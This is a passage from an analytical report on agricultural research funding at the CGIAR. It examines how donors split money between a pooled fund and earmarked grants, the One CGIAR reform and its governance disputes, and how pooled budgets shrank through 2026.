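It is also hard to credit the Fund with growth that began before it existed. Food prices had jumped in 2007 and 2008, and governments promised more money for food security at a summit in L'Aquila in 2009. Donors had also set a target of $1 billion a year for the CGIAR. Wadsworth concedes that nobody can say what would have happened without the Fund, and he calls the record receipts of 2013 a "bulge" caused by the effort to reach that target. By 2018 revenue had fallen back to $850 million. From 2010 to 2018, it grew about 3% a year before adjusting for inflation.

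The pool supplied roughly $150 million of a $420 million increase in the centers' funding between 2010 and 2014. In 2010 the centers had $229 million in unrestricted funding, about 34% of a total of some $670 million. In 2014 they spent $382 million of pooled money, about 35% of the total. Window 3 supplied more of the increase, about $240 million. The $150 million figure overstates the pool's contribution, because the centers were also spending money that had accumulated while the programs were starting. The pool took in only $300 million in 2014.

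Donors would probably have given most of the pooled money anyway. Wadsworth thinks that Windows 1 and 2 attracted most of the former unrestricted funding, which seems likely because the same donors had been giving it. If all of that funding, $229 million a year, moved to the pool, then the pool received about $370 million more over its first five years than the old arrangement would have brought in, and $50 million of that was the World Bank's double payment. In 2015 the pool received $229 million, the same amount as unrestricted funding in 2010 but worth less because of inflation.

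Window 3 also contained relabeled money, though the amount is harder to determine. The Gates Foundation put $44 million more into Window 3 in 2014 than in 2011 and cut its bilateral grants by $35 million, so about four fifths of the increase was money moved from bilateral grants. Measured from 2012, when the foundation gave unusually little, the relabeled share is less than a third. The United States gave $92 million more through Window 3 in 2014 than in 2011 and $21 million less in bilateral grants. Some of the Window 3 increase replaced payments through an older trust fund, but total American support still grew from $93 million to $170 million.

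So the Fund may well have helped bring in new money, most of it earmarked. Wadsworth suspects that Window 3 also diverted money that would otherwise have gone into the pool, since bilateral funding stayed at around $500 million while Window 3 grew. The totals are consistent with this, but the Gates Foundation had never put more than $2 million a year into the pool, so its Window 3 money is very unlikely to have been diverted from there.

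### Why donors stayed with the tied channels

A donor could help govern the common fund without pooling its own money. Of the ten Fund Council members that answered the mid-term review panel's questions, three (the United States, the Gates Foundation and the European Commission) gave only or mainly through Window 3 and bilateral grants. In 2014 the United States put $750,000 of its $170 million contribution into Window 1. It could help approve the program budgets that British and Swedish money would pay for, and still fund its own projects.

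This explains why a donor lost so little by earmarking, but not why it would want to earmark. The panel heard that a role in governance had encouraged some donors to give through Windows 1 and 2. Tying seats to pooled money might have drawn in more donors, but the largest ones could have gone back to bilateral grants, and the Fund would then have lost the levy it collected on Window 3.

Donors that did pool their money had grounds to doubt how the CGIAR used it. The Fund Council approved the programs one after another over about 18 months, so it never compared them side by side. Pooled money made up 82% of the approved budget for the climate program but 18% of the one for wheat. Wadsworth could find no set of priorities that explained such differences, and he thought they mostly reflected what the lead centers had received in the past. Several program directors also complained to the panel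 that they couldn't see how the yearly division of Window 1 was decided.

The United Kingdom acted on such doubts. It had been the largest giver to Window 1 in most years. In 2015, after an independent review of the programs' performance, it moved much of its money to selected programs through Window 2:

| United Kingdom | 2014 | 2015 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Window 1 | $53m | $16m |
| Window 2 | $8m | $38m |
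| Window 3 | $26m | $17m |

The British case suggests that donors don't earmark only for visibility or national advantage. Britain had accepted the common plan, but after looking at the results it decided it could choose better. The other donors still lost out, because Window 1 money had to cover whatever Window 2 donors chose not to fund.

Window 1 lost about $80 million that year, only part of it because of earmarking. The United Kingdom accounted for $37 million of the loss and the World Bank for $17 million. Canada, Sweden and others gave less because of budget cuts or a stronger dollar. Windows 2 and 3 together grew by only about $36 million, so over half of the lost money was not replaced elsewhere in the Fund.

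### Money that came late

Evaluators of the research programs found pooled money less dependable than project grants, and the way the Fund raised money helps explain why. The 2008 panel had wanted replenishments, in which donors meet every few years and pledge for several years ahead. Advisers suggested this to the Fund Council in 2012, and later reviews repeated the suggestion, but the Council never decided whether to adopt it. Donors could still sign multi-year agreements individually, and 18 such agreements covered about 40% of the Fund's receipts by 2014. The Fund Office had to guess the rest from donors' past behavior and informal talks.

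Its guesses for the pool turned out too low in the first years and too high when it mattered:

| Pooled receipts | Forecast in January | Received |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | $256m | $301m |
| 2013 | $285m | $353m |
| 2014 | $287m | $300m |
| 2015 | $260m | $230m |

(The 2012 figure for receipts is lower than the one implied by the table of channels. Wadsworth gives both without explaining the difference.)

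Donors also paid late, mostly in the last three or four months of the year. For a while this did little harm, because the Fund began each year with money left over from the last. But it had $200 million at the start of 2014 and only $64 million a year later, so in 2015 it couldn't pay the centers early. That year's receipts also fell short. The Consortium revised its plan as forecasts changed, so centers faced cuts mid-year.

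Some of the most supportive donors made this worse. The United Kingdom promised a basic amount and added to it near the end of the year if other aid programs had underspent. Several other donors did the same. Window 1 was ideal for these late payments because the money didn't need to be assigned to a project. An unexpected $10 million in December is welcome but of little use for hiring a plant breeder.

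Late payment is a weak reason for donors to earmark, because they were the ones paying late. It probably increased earmarking by changing how the centers raised money. Directors who couldn't count on the common fund spent more time looking for projects, so donors who might have contributed to the fund received more proposals for individual projects.

Wadsworth points out that many CGIAR donors also support the Global Fund, which pays for work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, raises long-term pledges and severely limits earmarking. So these governments are able to give money without tight restrictions. One likely difference is that the CGIAR's centers were older than the common fund, had their own reputations and could sign contracts with anybody. A donor that disliked the CGIAR Fund's rules could still fund the same scientists by contracting directly with their center.

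### What centers did when the pool fell short

Between 2011 and 2014 the programs received 35% less pooled money than the Fund Council had approved. They raised 3% more from Window 3 and bilateral grants than they had planned:

| Program | Pooled: approved / received | Tied: planned / raised | Share of total budget received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food policy | $141m / $72m | $124m / $189m | 98% |
| Rice | $306m / $139m | $169m / $240m | 80% |
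| Climate | $259m / $166m | $55m / $82m | 79% |
| Dryland cereals | $47m / $21m | $38m / $25m | 54% |
| Wheat | $41m / $41m | $187m / $72m | 50% |
| All sixteen | $1,700m / $1,097m | $1,521m / $1,573m | 83% |

The food policy program ended up almost as large as planned, but 28% of its funding was pooled, compared with 53% in the plan the Council had approved. Eight of the sixteen programs made up for missing pooled money with funding from outside the pool. The dryland cereals and humid tropics programs couldn't, and they shrank.

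The shortfall arose partly because the budgets were optimistic. Centers had written them before the Fund existed, when nobody knew how much it would raise, and the pool's actual receipts were fairly steady until 2015. The budgets still mattered, because a center that plans for $306 million and gets $139 million has to find project funding or drop work.

It is less certain that the shortfall in pooled money caused the extra fundraising. Wadsworth wondered whether the Consortium had considered how much project money a program could raise when it divided Window 1. If so, a program's ability to find projects reduced its share of the pool, and so caused the shortfall. Wheat fits either explanation, as it received its whole pooled budget and raised little else.

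Project money could make up a shortfall in the budget without paying for the research that had gone unfunded. One of the rice program's milestones for 2018 was to map where pests and diseases occurred and where breeders could use certain resistant rice lines. According to CGIAR (2019), the program changed this milestone, partly because it lacked common operating funds, and turned to a joint strategy for specific sites that had bilateral funding. No single project donor had much reason to pay for a map of disease across many countries. Other programs also postponed milestones that year for lack of money.

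Donors were discussing whether a program that raised more project money than planned should lose pooled money in return, to keep its total under the cap. Wadsworth worried that this could turn the programs into collections of unconnected projects. But the existing rule had a similar result, since it let programs replace pooled money with project money and go on as before.

### The World Bank cuts its grant

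Early in 2015, World Bank officials began telling CGIAR leaders, though not in writing, that they meant to end the Bank's support within two years. The Hagstrom Report's *World Bank continues CGIAR funding only after U.S. push to maintain it* (2015) reports that the head of the American aid agency wrote to the Bank's president in February to object. In July, 46 American farm and research groups and the two senior members of the Senate's agriculture committee also objected.

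The Bank then agreed to give $30 million a year instead of $50 million, and not to go below $30 million before 2019. Juergen Voegele, its senior director for agriculture, wrote that the CGIAR needed a funding model that depended less on the Bank's budget.

The cut hit Window 1 directly because the Bank put all of its contribution there. The Bank had already reduced its payment to $47 million in 2014. Even after the cut, it supplied over a quarter of Window 1 in 2015. Peter McPherson, who had organized the American letters, called the decision "a signal to other donors". There isn't much evidence that other donors followed the Bank, since Sweden and Canada had their own budget problems and the United Kingdom had its performance review.

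The American campaign is also a fair example of free riding. The United States gave half a million dollars to Window 1 that year and $145 million to Window 3, while its officials urged the Bank to keep paying for the common program. They may have thought the Bank was the right institution for that job. The Bank had held the same view for forty years, and most other donors had come to rely on it.

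### One council instead of two boards

In 2014 a panel led by John Beddington, a former chief science adviser to the British government, interviewed donors, center directors and program leaders for the mid-term review of the CGIAR's reform. The panel credited the reform with bringing centers together in joint programs and improving donors' attention to results. Funding had also doubled over five years, but the panel thought it "most telling" that the Fund Council had failed to get as much of it into Windows 1 and 2 as it wanted.

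The panel put much of the blame on the two boards, one for the funders and one for the centers. Each had its own office, and they disagreed about which was in charge. The centers often felt that the Consortium Board didn't speak for them. The Fund Council approved programs every few years and had little to decide in between. The common strategy was not much help in choosing programs because its goals were very broad. The panel recommended a single board with seats for donors, centers, developing countries, companies and civil society.

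The panel was resigned to earmarking. Donors were sovereign and had their own priorities, and the panel saw no evidence that this would change. It advised the CGIAR to care more about the total amount of money for good research than about the balance between the Windows. This makes sense if tied money mostly adds to untied money rather than replacing it, which the panel didn't try to establish. The panel also hoped that a better strategy would persuade donors to pool more. That might have persuaded a donor like the United Kingdom, which had left Window 1 over concerns about performance, but it would have done little to sway the European Commission, which used only Window 3 and bilateral contracts and funded specific projects.

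According to IISD (2016), a news service on sustainable development, the Fund Council agreed in April 2015 to replace both bodies, and the new System Council first met in July 2016 with Voegele as chair. The CGIAR also merged the two central offices into one in Montpellier. Beddington's panel had asked for a single board, but a System Management Board, which appointed the executive director, sat alongside the Council.

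The new arrangement gave funders and centers a better chance to settle budgets together. But it kept the three Windows and left bilateral grants outside the Fund, so donors gained as much from earmarking as before. The pool provided 19% of revenue in 2017, the first full year of the new Council, and 22%, or about $187 million, in 2018. That was some $40 million less than the unrestricted money the centers had received in 2010, before the common fund existed.

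## What did the One CGIAR reform promise, and how much money did it pool?

In 2018 the System Council formed a group to propose bolder changes, with members from the Council, the central management board and the centers. On 13 November 2019, meeting in Chengdu, China, the Council unanimously endorsed the group's recommendations under the name "One CGIAR". CGIAR (2020) lists them with these dates:

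| Recommendation | Main change | Date |
|---|---|---|
| A shared mission | One research strategy to 2030, with five areas of impact | End of 2020 |
| Unified governance | Members of the central board also hold two thirds of the votes on every center's board | 1 October 2020 |
| Institutional integration | One executive team above the center directors; shared staff rules, IT and finance | Team by July 2020, services in 2021–22 |
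| A new way of organizing research | Large projects across centers, with money for three years at a time | 1 January 2022 |
| More, and pooled, funding | At least 50% of funding through Windows 1 and 2, then at least 70% | End of 2022, end of 2024 |

The pooled share was 24% in 2019, so donors had three years to double it and five to almost triple it. The target applied to the CGIAR as a whole, with no quotas for individual donors, so a donor could vote for 50% and expect the others to provide it. The recommendations also counted Window 2 as pooled and let donors use it for projects in regions they favored, so a donor could help meet the target and still choose the program.

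The Council also wanted to double total funding from its 2018 level, and the CGIAR's fundraisers soon aimed for $2 billion a year by 2030. Raising total funding conflicts to some extent with raising the pooled share, because a $10 million project grant to one center increases the total but lowers the share that is pooled. Pooling 70% of $2 billion would require donors to contribute $1.4 billion a year to the pool, about seven times what they gave it in 2019.

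A less prominent part of the fifth recommendation would have made earmarking more expensive. The Council endorsed a single overhead rate for nearly all contributions, high enough to cover the full indirect costs of the centers and the central organization. Unrestricted money would then no longer have subsidized tied grants. According to CGIAR, the centers' indirect costs averaged 16.8% of their total costs in 2023, so donors that had been paying much less would have faced a noticeable increase. The new rate was supposed to replace the 2% levy, but the 2026 budget still includes the levy.

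### How the pool paid for the Initiatives

The large projects became known as Initiatives. Scientists from several centers worked on each one. The Initiatives were divided among three Science Groups, one each for breeding, farming systems and food policy. The Council approved a first set in December 2021 and a second in March 2022. By 2024 there were 32 Initiatives, plus five platforms for subjects such as gender and climate.

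Only pooled money could pay for an Initiative. In its financing plan for 2022–24, CGIAR (2021) distinguished "portfolio" money, which the Council could divide among the Initiatives, from "designated" money, for which the donor chose the Initiative. The CGIAR closed Window 2 and moved the donor's choice into Window 1, where all the money counted as pooled.

Under the old common fund, a Window 2 gift to a program usually reduced what the program received from Window 1. The CGIAR now wanted designated money to be "additive", so that an Initiative would receive it on top of its portfolio money. But the Council would revise portfolio allocations every year to account for the designated money it expected, so it could still offset a donor's gift.

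Donors designated more than half of the pool. A chart in the CGIAR's 2023 financial report appears to show these contributions:

| Contributions to the pool | Free for the portfolio | Tied to a program or Initiative |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $88m | $108m |
| 2021 | $95m | $95m |
| 2022 | $120m | $161m |
| 2023 | $138m | $185m |

Unrestricted money in the pool grew by $50 million in four years, while restricted money in the pool grew by $77 million. In 2023 the unrestricted part was equal to only about a sixth of the CGIAR's revenue.

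When the Council approved the financing plan, donors had indicated that they would give the pool about $302 million in 2022, $343 million in 2023 and $366 million in 2024. For 2022 the CGIAR set aside $27 million for its central budget and $6 million for the levy, which left $269 million for research. The largest Initiative, on faster breeding, was to get $26.0 million and the genebanks $24.9 million, while an Initiative on fragile places would get nothing until 2024. For 2024 the planners set an "aspirational" research budget of $714 million, nearly twice what donors expected to give.

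The target was out of reach by the donors' own figures. For $302 million to be half of all funding in 2022, the total could be no more than $604 million, but the CGIAR had received $756 million in 2021. The planners still described a 55% increase in pooled money as "in line with the ambition" of 2019. They may have confused a 55% increase with a 50% share, or judged that pooled funding was moving in the right direction.

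### Tied projects under the same plan

Under the 2019 recommendations, many bilateral projects would continue, but the CGIAR was to give them common templates, enforce standard charges for indirect costs and limit the number of small ones. It still had about 3,200 bilateral grants in 2022, according to an October progress report to the Council (CGIAR 2022). That year the CGIAR's senior leaders agreed that centers would go on finding and running their own tied projects, with a common approach to project quality and fit with the strategy.

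The CGIAR also designed a way for donors to link their own projects more closely to the Initiatives. A donor could pay for a project through Window 3 or a bilateral grant and have a Science Group oversee it. The project had to complement the Initiatives and use the same planning and reporting systems, but the donor still decided what it was for. Donors could also use this option to fund genome editing, which Window 1 couldn't fund.

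By 2024 there were six of these Science Group Projects, according to CGIAR's *Portfolio Practice Change (Type 3) Report 2024* (2025). Most were for crop breeding, including work on rice, root crops, and legumes and dryland cereals in Africa. Together they were worth $49 million, or about 8% of all Window 3 and bilateral money that year. For the rest, donors and centers only had to show that a project fit the common strategy, which excluded very little.

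### How much money the CGIAR pooled

| Year | Total | Pooled | Tied (Window 3 and bilateral) | Pooled share | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $816m | $196m | $620m | 24% | |
| 2020 | $723m | $188m | $535m | 26% | |
| 2021 | $756m | $189m | $567m | 25% | |
| 2022 | $771m | $236m | $518m | 31% | 50% |
| 2023 | $870m | $302m | $528m | 35% | |
| 2024 | $1,050m | about $357m | about $651m | 34% | 70% |

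The first three rows come from the October 2022 progress report and show what donors gave, apparently to all fifteen centers. The next two show the revenue of twelve centers and the central organization, calculated from the 2023 financial report, and the last row adds a thirteenth center. From 2022 the totals include some other income, and leaving it out would raise the pooled shares by one or two percentage points.

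Donors missed the 2022 target by about $150 million and the 2024 target by about $380 million. But they did put far more into the pool. Measured by contributions, the pool grew from $190 million in 2021 to $281 million in 2022 and $323 million in 2023, which CGIAR calls a ten-year record. (The old fund took in $353 million in 2013, which was worth considerably more after inflation.)

In October 2022 the CGIAR reported to the Council that pooled money was rising by about half that year and would make up 33% of the total, and that the 50% target was "unlikely to be reached". It attributed 65% of the increase to donors moving money from other channels and 35% to growth, which would mean that around $60 million of the extra $94 million had already been reaching the CGIAR as earmarked money. This is one of the few estimates of how far a pool replaced earmarked money, but the CGIAR didn't explain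 how it calculated this. Payments into Window 3 also rose that year, from $230 million to $314 million, although the financing plan had predicted a 32% fall. Some of these payments may have been advances for later years, since Window 3 payments fell back to $244 million in 2023.

The CGIAR then forecast $342 million in pooled funding and $574 million in tied funding for 2024, which would have made the pool 37% of the total. The pool slightly exceeded its forecast, but its share was below 37% because tied funding reached about $651 million.

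Official reports give several other percentages, and they don't all measure the same thing:

| Percentage | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (2021) | Donors' contributions to Windows 1 and 2 | All donor funding, $756m |
| 30% (2021) | Revenue from Windows 1 and 2 | All revenue, $839m |
| 33% (2021) | Spending from Windows 1 and 2 | All spending on the research programs |
| 34% (2024) | Revenue from Window 1 | All revenue, $1,050m |
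| "Nearly 40 percent" (2024) | Initiatives and platforms ($322m) and Science Group Projects ($49m) | All pooled and other funding |

The 30% for 2021 comes from CGIAR's *Financial highlights* and the 33% from the annual financial report by CGIAR (2022). Revenue can differ from contributions because centers usually count a grant as revenue when they spend it. The old research programs ended in 2021 and centers had to return unspent pooled money, so they had good reason to spend their savings from earlier years. In 2022, pooled revenue was instead lower than contributions, at $236 million compared with $281 million, because the Initiatives were just starting and spent only 79% of their budget. Measured by revenue, the pooled share therefore rose only from 30% to 31% in the reform's first full year of research.

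The comparison also depends on which centers are counted. CGIAR's *2022 Financial Highlights and Dashboards* (2023) lists 2021 revenue as $839 million for the whole system but $702 million for the twelve centers that later joined the shared agreement. If the other three relied more on project grants than the twelve, dropping them from the accounts raised the pooled share even if no donor changed its behavior.

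The 2024 figure of "nearly 40 percent" is the easiest to misread, because it looks like the pooled share, which was actually lower. It includes $49 million of tied money and leaves out the pooled money that paid for central costs. It also implies total funding of a little over $925 million, presumably an early estimate. The Initiatives, platforms and linked projects made up 35% of the later total of $1,050 million.

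### Who should run the centers?

Defenders of the reform had long-standing complaints about the existing system. In its June 2020 fundraising strategy, the CGIAR said it wanted less duplication and less competition among the centers for grants (CGIAR, 2020). It attributed the thousands of bilateral projects to the pool's failure to attract most of the money, which had led centers to raise their own. Consultants later found that the centers used at least five different accounting and management systems, and that finance staff still made 40% of their entries by hand. They estimated that shared services could save $16–20 million a year from the end of 2024. Those savings are worthwhile but equal only about 2% of the CGIAR's revenue, and the CGIAR had estimated in 2021 that the transition would cost about $100 million over five years.

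Much of the opposition concerned the center boards. According to Morrow Sodali's *CGIAR Unified Governance Review* (2023), an independent review by a consulting firm, the reformers first intended a common board that would in effect govern every center. Its members would start with two thirds of the votes on each center's board and gradually take over the remaining seats. The centers objected that this would conflict with their host-country agreements, so the reformers limited the common members to two thirds.

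A host-country agreement gives a center legal status in the country where it is headquartered, along with tax exemptions and often land, laboratories or a genebank. In return, the government usually gets seats on the board. Some governments had signed these agreements on the understanding that the center was autonomous, and an outside majority on its board put that autonomy in doubt. One center director warned the reviewers that a minister's signature was all it would take to end such an agreement.

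This legal danger may have been smaller than it sounded. When Morrow Sodali surveyed 145 people involved in running the CGIAR, the statement that center boards met their obligations to host countries was among the ten that scored highest. But a mistake would be serious for a center whose campus belongs to the government. Host countries, whose contributions rarely appear as money in the CGIAR's accounts, also felt that the reformers had hardly consulted them. Some people told the reviewers that this was an important reason certain centers stayed out.

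Centers also feared control from above. Under the 2019 recommendations, they would change from "self-standing institutions" into the "building blocks" of One CGIAR, and their directors would report to a new executive team. A center board member told Morrow Sodali that the first organization chart left out the words "center" and "DG" (director general). In 2022 the CGIAR conceded that its first design hadn't made the centers' continuing role clear. It changed the design to a "matrix", in which staff belong to a center and also work in a global group.

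The reviewers found a strong perception that funders, particularly those from rich countries, had driven the reform. Centers were represented in the group that wrote the recommendations, so funders hadn't simply dictated them. But the center managers' suspicion is understandable, because funders had approved the recommendations through a Council in which centers had no vote, and were asking centers to give up control while still making most of their own grants outside the pool.

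Almost all of these comments are anonymous remarks by people with a stake in the outcome. But the reviewers talked to every side, in 64 interviews, and some of the evidence supports the reformers. A host-country representative said that each center director used to be "an emperor with their own kingdom" and that scientists now worked together. A center board member credited One CGIAR with reducing competition between centers.

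### The agreement of 2023 and the retreat from common boards

The dispute came to a head over the reformers' draft arrangement for managing staff across the centers' legal boundaries. In discussing it, the parties discovered that they disagreed about what One CGIAR was for. In April 2022 they began work on an Integration Framework Agreement to settle this. The chair of one center's board and the CGIAR's executive managing director jointly led the drafting, and each center's board was consulted twice.

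The boards of twelve centers and the central organization approved the agreement in February 2023, and a thirteenth center, ICRISAT, followed in October. The forestry and agroforestry centers stayed out. The signatories committed to a common strategy, closer operational cooperation and unified governance, but only in ways that fitted their own mandates, charters and host-country agreements. New common rules would need each signatory's approval. The agreement also called for an independent review of the common boards within the year, and Morrow Sodali carried it out.

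By then the common boards were overloaded, a problem that had little to do with autonomy. Seven people were serving on twelve center boards, each of which met twice a year, as well as on the central board. Their contracts were for 30 days a year, but one reported working 120. Center boards cut their meetings from two or three days to two or three hours and disbanded most of their committees. Some meetings couldn't make decisions because too few common members attended. About a third of the people surveyed thought the arrangement was fit for purpose, and 57% thought it wasn't.

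The common members were also reluctant to use the majority that the centers had been fighting, and they hardly ever did, since center boards mostly decided by consensus. Members were unsure whose interests to put first when they sat on a center's board, because the law required them to be loyal to that center but they owed their seats to the central organization.

At a workshop in Rabat in October 2023, representatives of the centers, funders and host countries agreed to give up the majority. CGIAR's *Update on the implementation of the Integrated Governance Arrangements* (2024) describes the new design. Each center board would have two members from the central board and one from a shared audit committee. The shared audit committee had been the most popular part of the reform. The central board would grow, and the System Council would appoint its members from a list drawn up by a committee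 of funders, host countries and centers. All the signatories and the Council approved this by the end of December.

Center directors also got their own forum to decide, by consensus, which services to integrate, which to coordinate and which to leave alone. They began with practical matters such as recruitment, cybersecurity and external audits. The funders gained a formal say over who sat on the central board just as that board lost its hold over the centers. (The balance later shifted again, and by 2026 the chairs of all the center boards sat on the central one.)

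### Why the CGIAR missed the target

The centers' resistance can't be the main reason, because donors could have met the target without them. A government doesn't need a center's permission to move $10 million from Window 3 to Window 1. By December 2021 donors had told the CGIAR roughly what they would give the pool in 2022, and they then gave 93% of that amount. But the amount was much lower than the target they had endorsed two years earlier.

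The timing also suggests that donors weren't simply waiting for the centers to cooperate. If they had been, the pool should have grown fastest after the centers signed the agreement in February 2023. But contributions rose by $91 million in 2022, when the dispute was at its worst, and by $42 million in 2023. The pooled share of revenue stayed about the same in 2024. This isn't conclusive, because the retreat from common boards may have discouraged some donors, and aid budgets and exchange rates also changed in those years.

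The European Commission had been unable to work with trust funds managed by the World Bank and found a way to make its first pooled contribution only in 2023. Germany made its first sizeable gift to the whole portfolio that year, and the United Kingdom returned to its earlier level of support. These cases show that donors could change how they gave, though it took them longer than the three years they had allowed themselves.

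Resistance from the centers probably made things worse. They kept looking for projects, so every donor that preferred to earmark had willing partners. In 2024 the Alliance of Bioversity International and CIAT, the joint organization of two centers, spent $187.1 million, according to its *Alliance Finances*. The Initiatives supplied $67.2 million of this, and bilateral and Window 3 projects supplied $112.3 million. A director who depends this much on project money can't leave fundraising to a central team and hope that the pool will grow.

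The reform also made pooled money less attractive in some ways. Management costs rose from 16% of pooled funding in 2020 to 21% in 2022, as the CGIAR filled senior posts in its new structure. Its financing plan had described the higher central costs as temporary, but the central organization's spending rose from $38 million in 2022 to $57 million in 2024. According to the CGIAR, Window 1 supplied $24 million of the central organization's 2024 budget, up from $14 million in 2023, not counting the levy and special projects. Donors that pooled their money were therefore paying for much of a reorganization that was supposed to benefit everyone. Centers also worried that the new pooled money came with more restrictions than the old and would leave them with deficits. A few did have small deficits in 2022, but all of them broke even or better in 2023.

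Donors and centers reinforced each other's caution. Morrow Sodali found that the reformers had relied mainly on money to persuade centers to integrate, and that centers kept depending on bilateral grants when the money didn't arrive as expected. A member of the executive team told the reviewers that the CGIAR could move towards unity only with "a big pot of money". Donors were cautious because they saw an organization still arguing about who was in charge.

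But the donors' caution mattered more than the centers'. If mutual distrust had been the only problem, a binding agreement between donors and centers could have solved it, because both would have preferred a large pool and an integrated CGIAR. A donor that values its own topic more than the common program still gains by earmarking, even after every center has integrated. The reform offered such a donor no matching money or extra votes for pooling, and it never replaced the levy with the overhead rate that would have ended the discount on tied grants. The Integration Framework Agreement bound the centers and the central organization, but donors didn't sign it.

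## Why did earmarking return inside the pooled fund after 2024?

Earmarking inside the pooled fund never stopped. The CGIAR closed Window 2 from 2022 to 2024, but donors could still name an Initiative for their Window 1 money, and in 2023 they did so for more than half of it. When the System Council reopened Window 2 in December 2024, it mostly restored a separate account for earmarking that was already happening. The size of the pool changed more, shrinking by about a third between the 2025 and 2026 budgets.

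### What the funding review was supposed to fix

In July 2023, at the Council's request, the CGIAR set up a Financial Model Reference Group to design a funding model for use from 2025. Its fourteen members included three center directors, Council members from the Gates Foundation and Switzerland, and Jonathan Wadsworth, who had run the old common fund's office. *Financial Model Reference Group Proposed funding model* (Grosso, 2024) presented the group's "working consensus" to the Council in May 2024.

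One argument for reopening Window 2 was that several donors preferred a window in which they could see where their money went. Another was that, while Window 2 was closed, staff had to track by hand which Window 1 money belonged to which Initiative. With separate accounts at the World Bank, a donor could name a program in its contribution agreement and the Bank would keep the record.

The group's other problem was paying for the system's central functions. Governance, independent advice and administration cost about $38 million a year, but the 2% levy brought in $16 million. Free Window 1 money filled much of the gap, which its donors disliked because they had meant it for research. The CGIAR also paid about $18 million a year towards the genebanks and had no common way to maintain its laboratories and other shared assets. Covering all of this would have meant raising the levy to about 6%,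 which the group feared the centers couldn't afford.

The group proposed a further 1% levy for shared assets and a cap on how much Window 1 money could go to central costs. The 2025 budget adopted a cap for governance and independent advice, but the 2025 and 2026 budgets contain only the old 2% levy.

The group's projections also show how far ambitions had fallen since One CGIAR. The group modeled total funding of $1 billion, $1.5 billion and $2 billion, assuming in every case that the pool would supply 32%, and didn't model the 70% target. At $2 billion, unrestricted money would no longer have to cover central costs, but this would come from growth in total funding, with donors still earmarking the same share of their money.

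### What donors may now name

The rules approved in December 2024 reserve Window 1 for untied money, except for gifts to certain system-wide functions such as impact assessment. Through Window 2, a donor can direct money to a specific program or accelerator, or to one of the roughly fifty "Areas of Work" within them. CGIAR (2024) explains that the Area of Work option was added after consultations with donors.

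Donors may give at most half of their pooled money to Areas of Work, except for genebanks. This sounds like a requirement to leave the other half free, but it isn't:

| How a donor splits $10m | Allowed? | Free for the whole portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| $10m to one Area of Work in the wider research portfolio | No | – |
| $5m to an Area of Work, $5m to the same program | Yes | $0 |
| $5m to an Area of Work, $5m to Window 1 | Yes | $5m |
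| $10m to a genebank Area of Work | Yes | $0 |

The cap stops a donor from treating the pool as a set of small projects, but it doesn't make the donor contribute to the common plan.

Planners can still offset some of the earmarking, as they could under the old common fund. For the 2026 budget, they first counted the money donors had earmarked for each program, then used Window 1 money to bring the programs closer to their intended sizes. So when a donor announces a gift for one program before the budget is final, it frees Window 1 money for other programs.

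Once the Council has approved the budget, the rule changes. Suppose a program is due $8 million from Window 2 and $12 million from Window 1. If another $3 million for the program arrives unexpectedly in February, it keeps its $12 million from Window 1 and ends up with $23 million. The CGIAR calls this "partial de-linking". It is a sensible rule, because a program can't plan if an unexpected gift may cost it money it was already promised. But it gives a donor that wants its earmark to increase a program's total funding a reason to announce it late, and a program director courting that donor has the same incentive. The CGIAR asks donors to name Areas of Work by November of the preceding year, which limits the problem for the tightest earmarks.

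### A smaller pool

The 2025 budget assumed that donors would give the pool $301 million in new money. Only 19% of that was already paid or confirmed in writing. The rest consisted of pledges and of contributions still under discussion, which the planners had discounted for risk. They knew aid budgets were weakening, but expected pledges from the 2023 climate summit to arrive.

The money fell well short. CGIAR put spending for 2025 at $264 million, against a budget of $344 million, and then set a much lower baseline for 2026:

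| | 2024 budget | 2025 budget | 2025 spending (estimate) | 2026 baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New contributions to the pool | $308m | $301m | – | $202m |
| Programs and accelerators | $323m | $289m | $220m | $177m |
| Whole pooled budget | $383m | $344m | $264m | $221m |

The total budget fell by 36% from 2025 to 2026, but the 2025 figure includes $33 million left over from the previous year. New contributions fell by 33%. The 2026 baseline is also a safer estimate than the 2025 one, because donors had paid or confirmed 42% of it when planning ended. If every expected contribution arrived in full, the 2026 budget would rise to $233.5 million.

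The cuts were very uneven:

| Program | 2025, as first approved | 2025, as revised in June | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breeding | $51.8m | $36.0m | $21.6m |
| Sustainable farming | $36.0m | $25.1m | $15.2m |
| Livestock and fish | $28.4m | $19.8m | $11.9m |
| Climate | $18.1m | $12.7m | $16.0m |
| Genebanks | $26.5m | $26.5m | $26.5m |

The genebanks kept their money because the Council had reserved it for them. Protecting that money is one of the clearest achievements of the common fund, since few project donors would pay to keep seeds alive for everyone. Breeding lost 58%, although it has the best-documented record of success. The planners allocated unrestricted money according to each program's expected impact in 2040, so they may have judged that other programs needed it more, or relied on donors to pay for breeding through projects.

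The planners had little free money to divide. Of the $104.1 million expected for 2026, about $20 million goes to central costs and $84.5 million to research. The genebanks and three accelerators are funded first from the pool and receive $46.5 million. If donors earmarked none of their money for those four, only $38 million in free money would be left for the nine other programs, which have a combined budget of $130.5 million. More would be left if donors did earmark some for the genebanks or accelerators, but either way the planners have limited room to correct donors' choices.

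The CGIAR projects no change for 2027 in new contributions, at $201.7 million, or in any program's budget. The Council took note of these figures in December 2025 but hasn't approved them as a budget. According to a June 2026 CGIAR update, planners have since revised their scenarios for pooled money, so the 2027 projection may be out of date.

### Did donors earmark more of what was left?

Unrestricted funding did not collapse, although the CGIAR's cash table shows $231 million coming into Window 1 in 2024 and a forecast of about $150 million for 2025. Part of that fall is probably a change of label, because donors that named an Initiative in 2024 paid into Window 1, whereas donors that named a program in 2025 paid into Window 2.

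A better comparison separates free from named money, whichever window it came through:

| Contributions to the pool | Free | Named by the donor | Share named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, received | $138m | $185m | 57% |
| 2025, budget | $133m | $162m | 54% |
| 2026, baseline | $104m | $94m | 46% |

(The shares are of all new contributions. In the last two rows these include a few million dollars for the levy, which the other columns leave out.)

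If the planners' assumptions are right, the earmarked share of the pool has fallen since Window 2 reopened. Unrestricted money is down by a quarter since 2023 and earmarked money by about half. However, a rough estimate from the CGIAR's head of donor relations in spring 2025 suggests that the earmarked share has risen. It put pooled money at a third of total funding, and Window 1 at a third of that. Reopening Window 2 did not stop the pool from shrinking, though nobody knows how much donors would have given without it.

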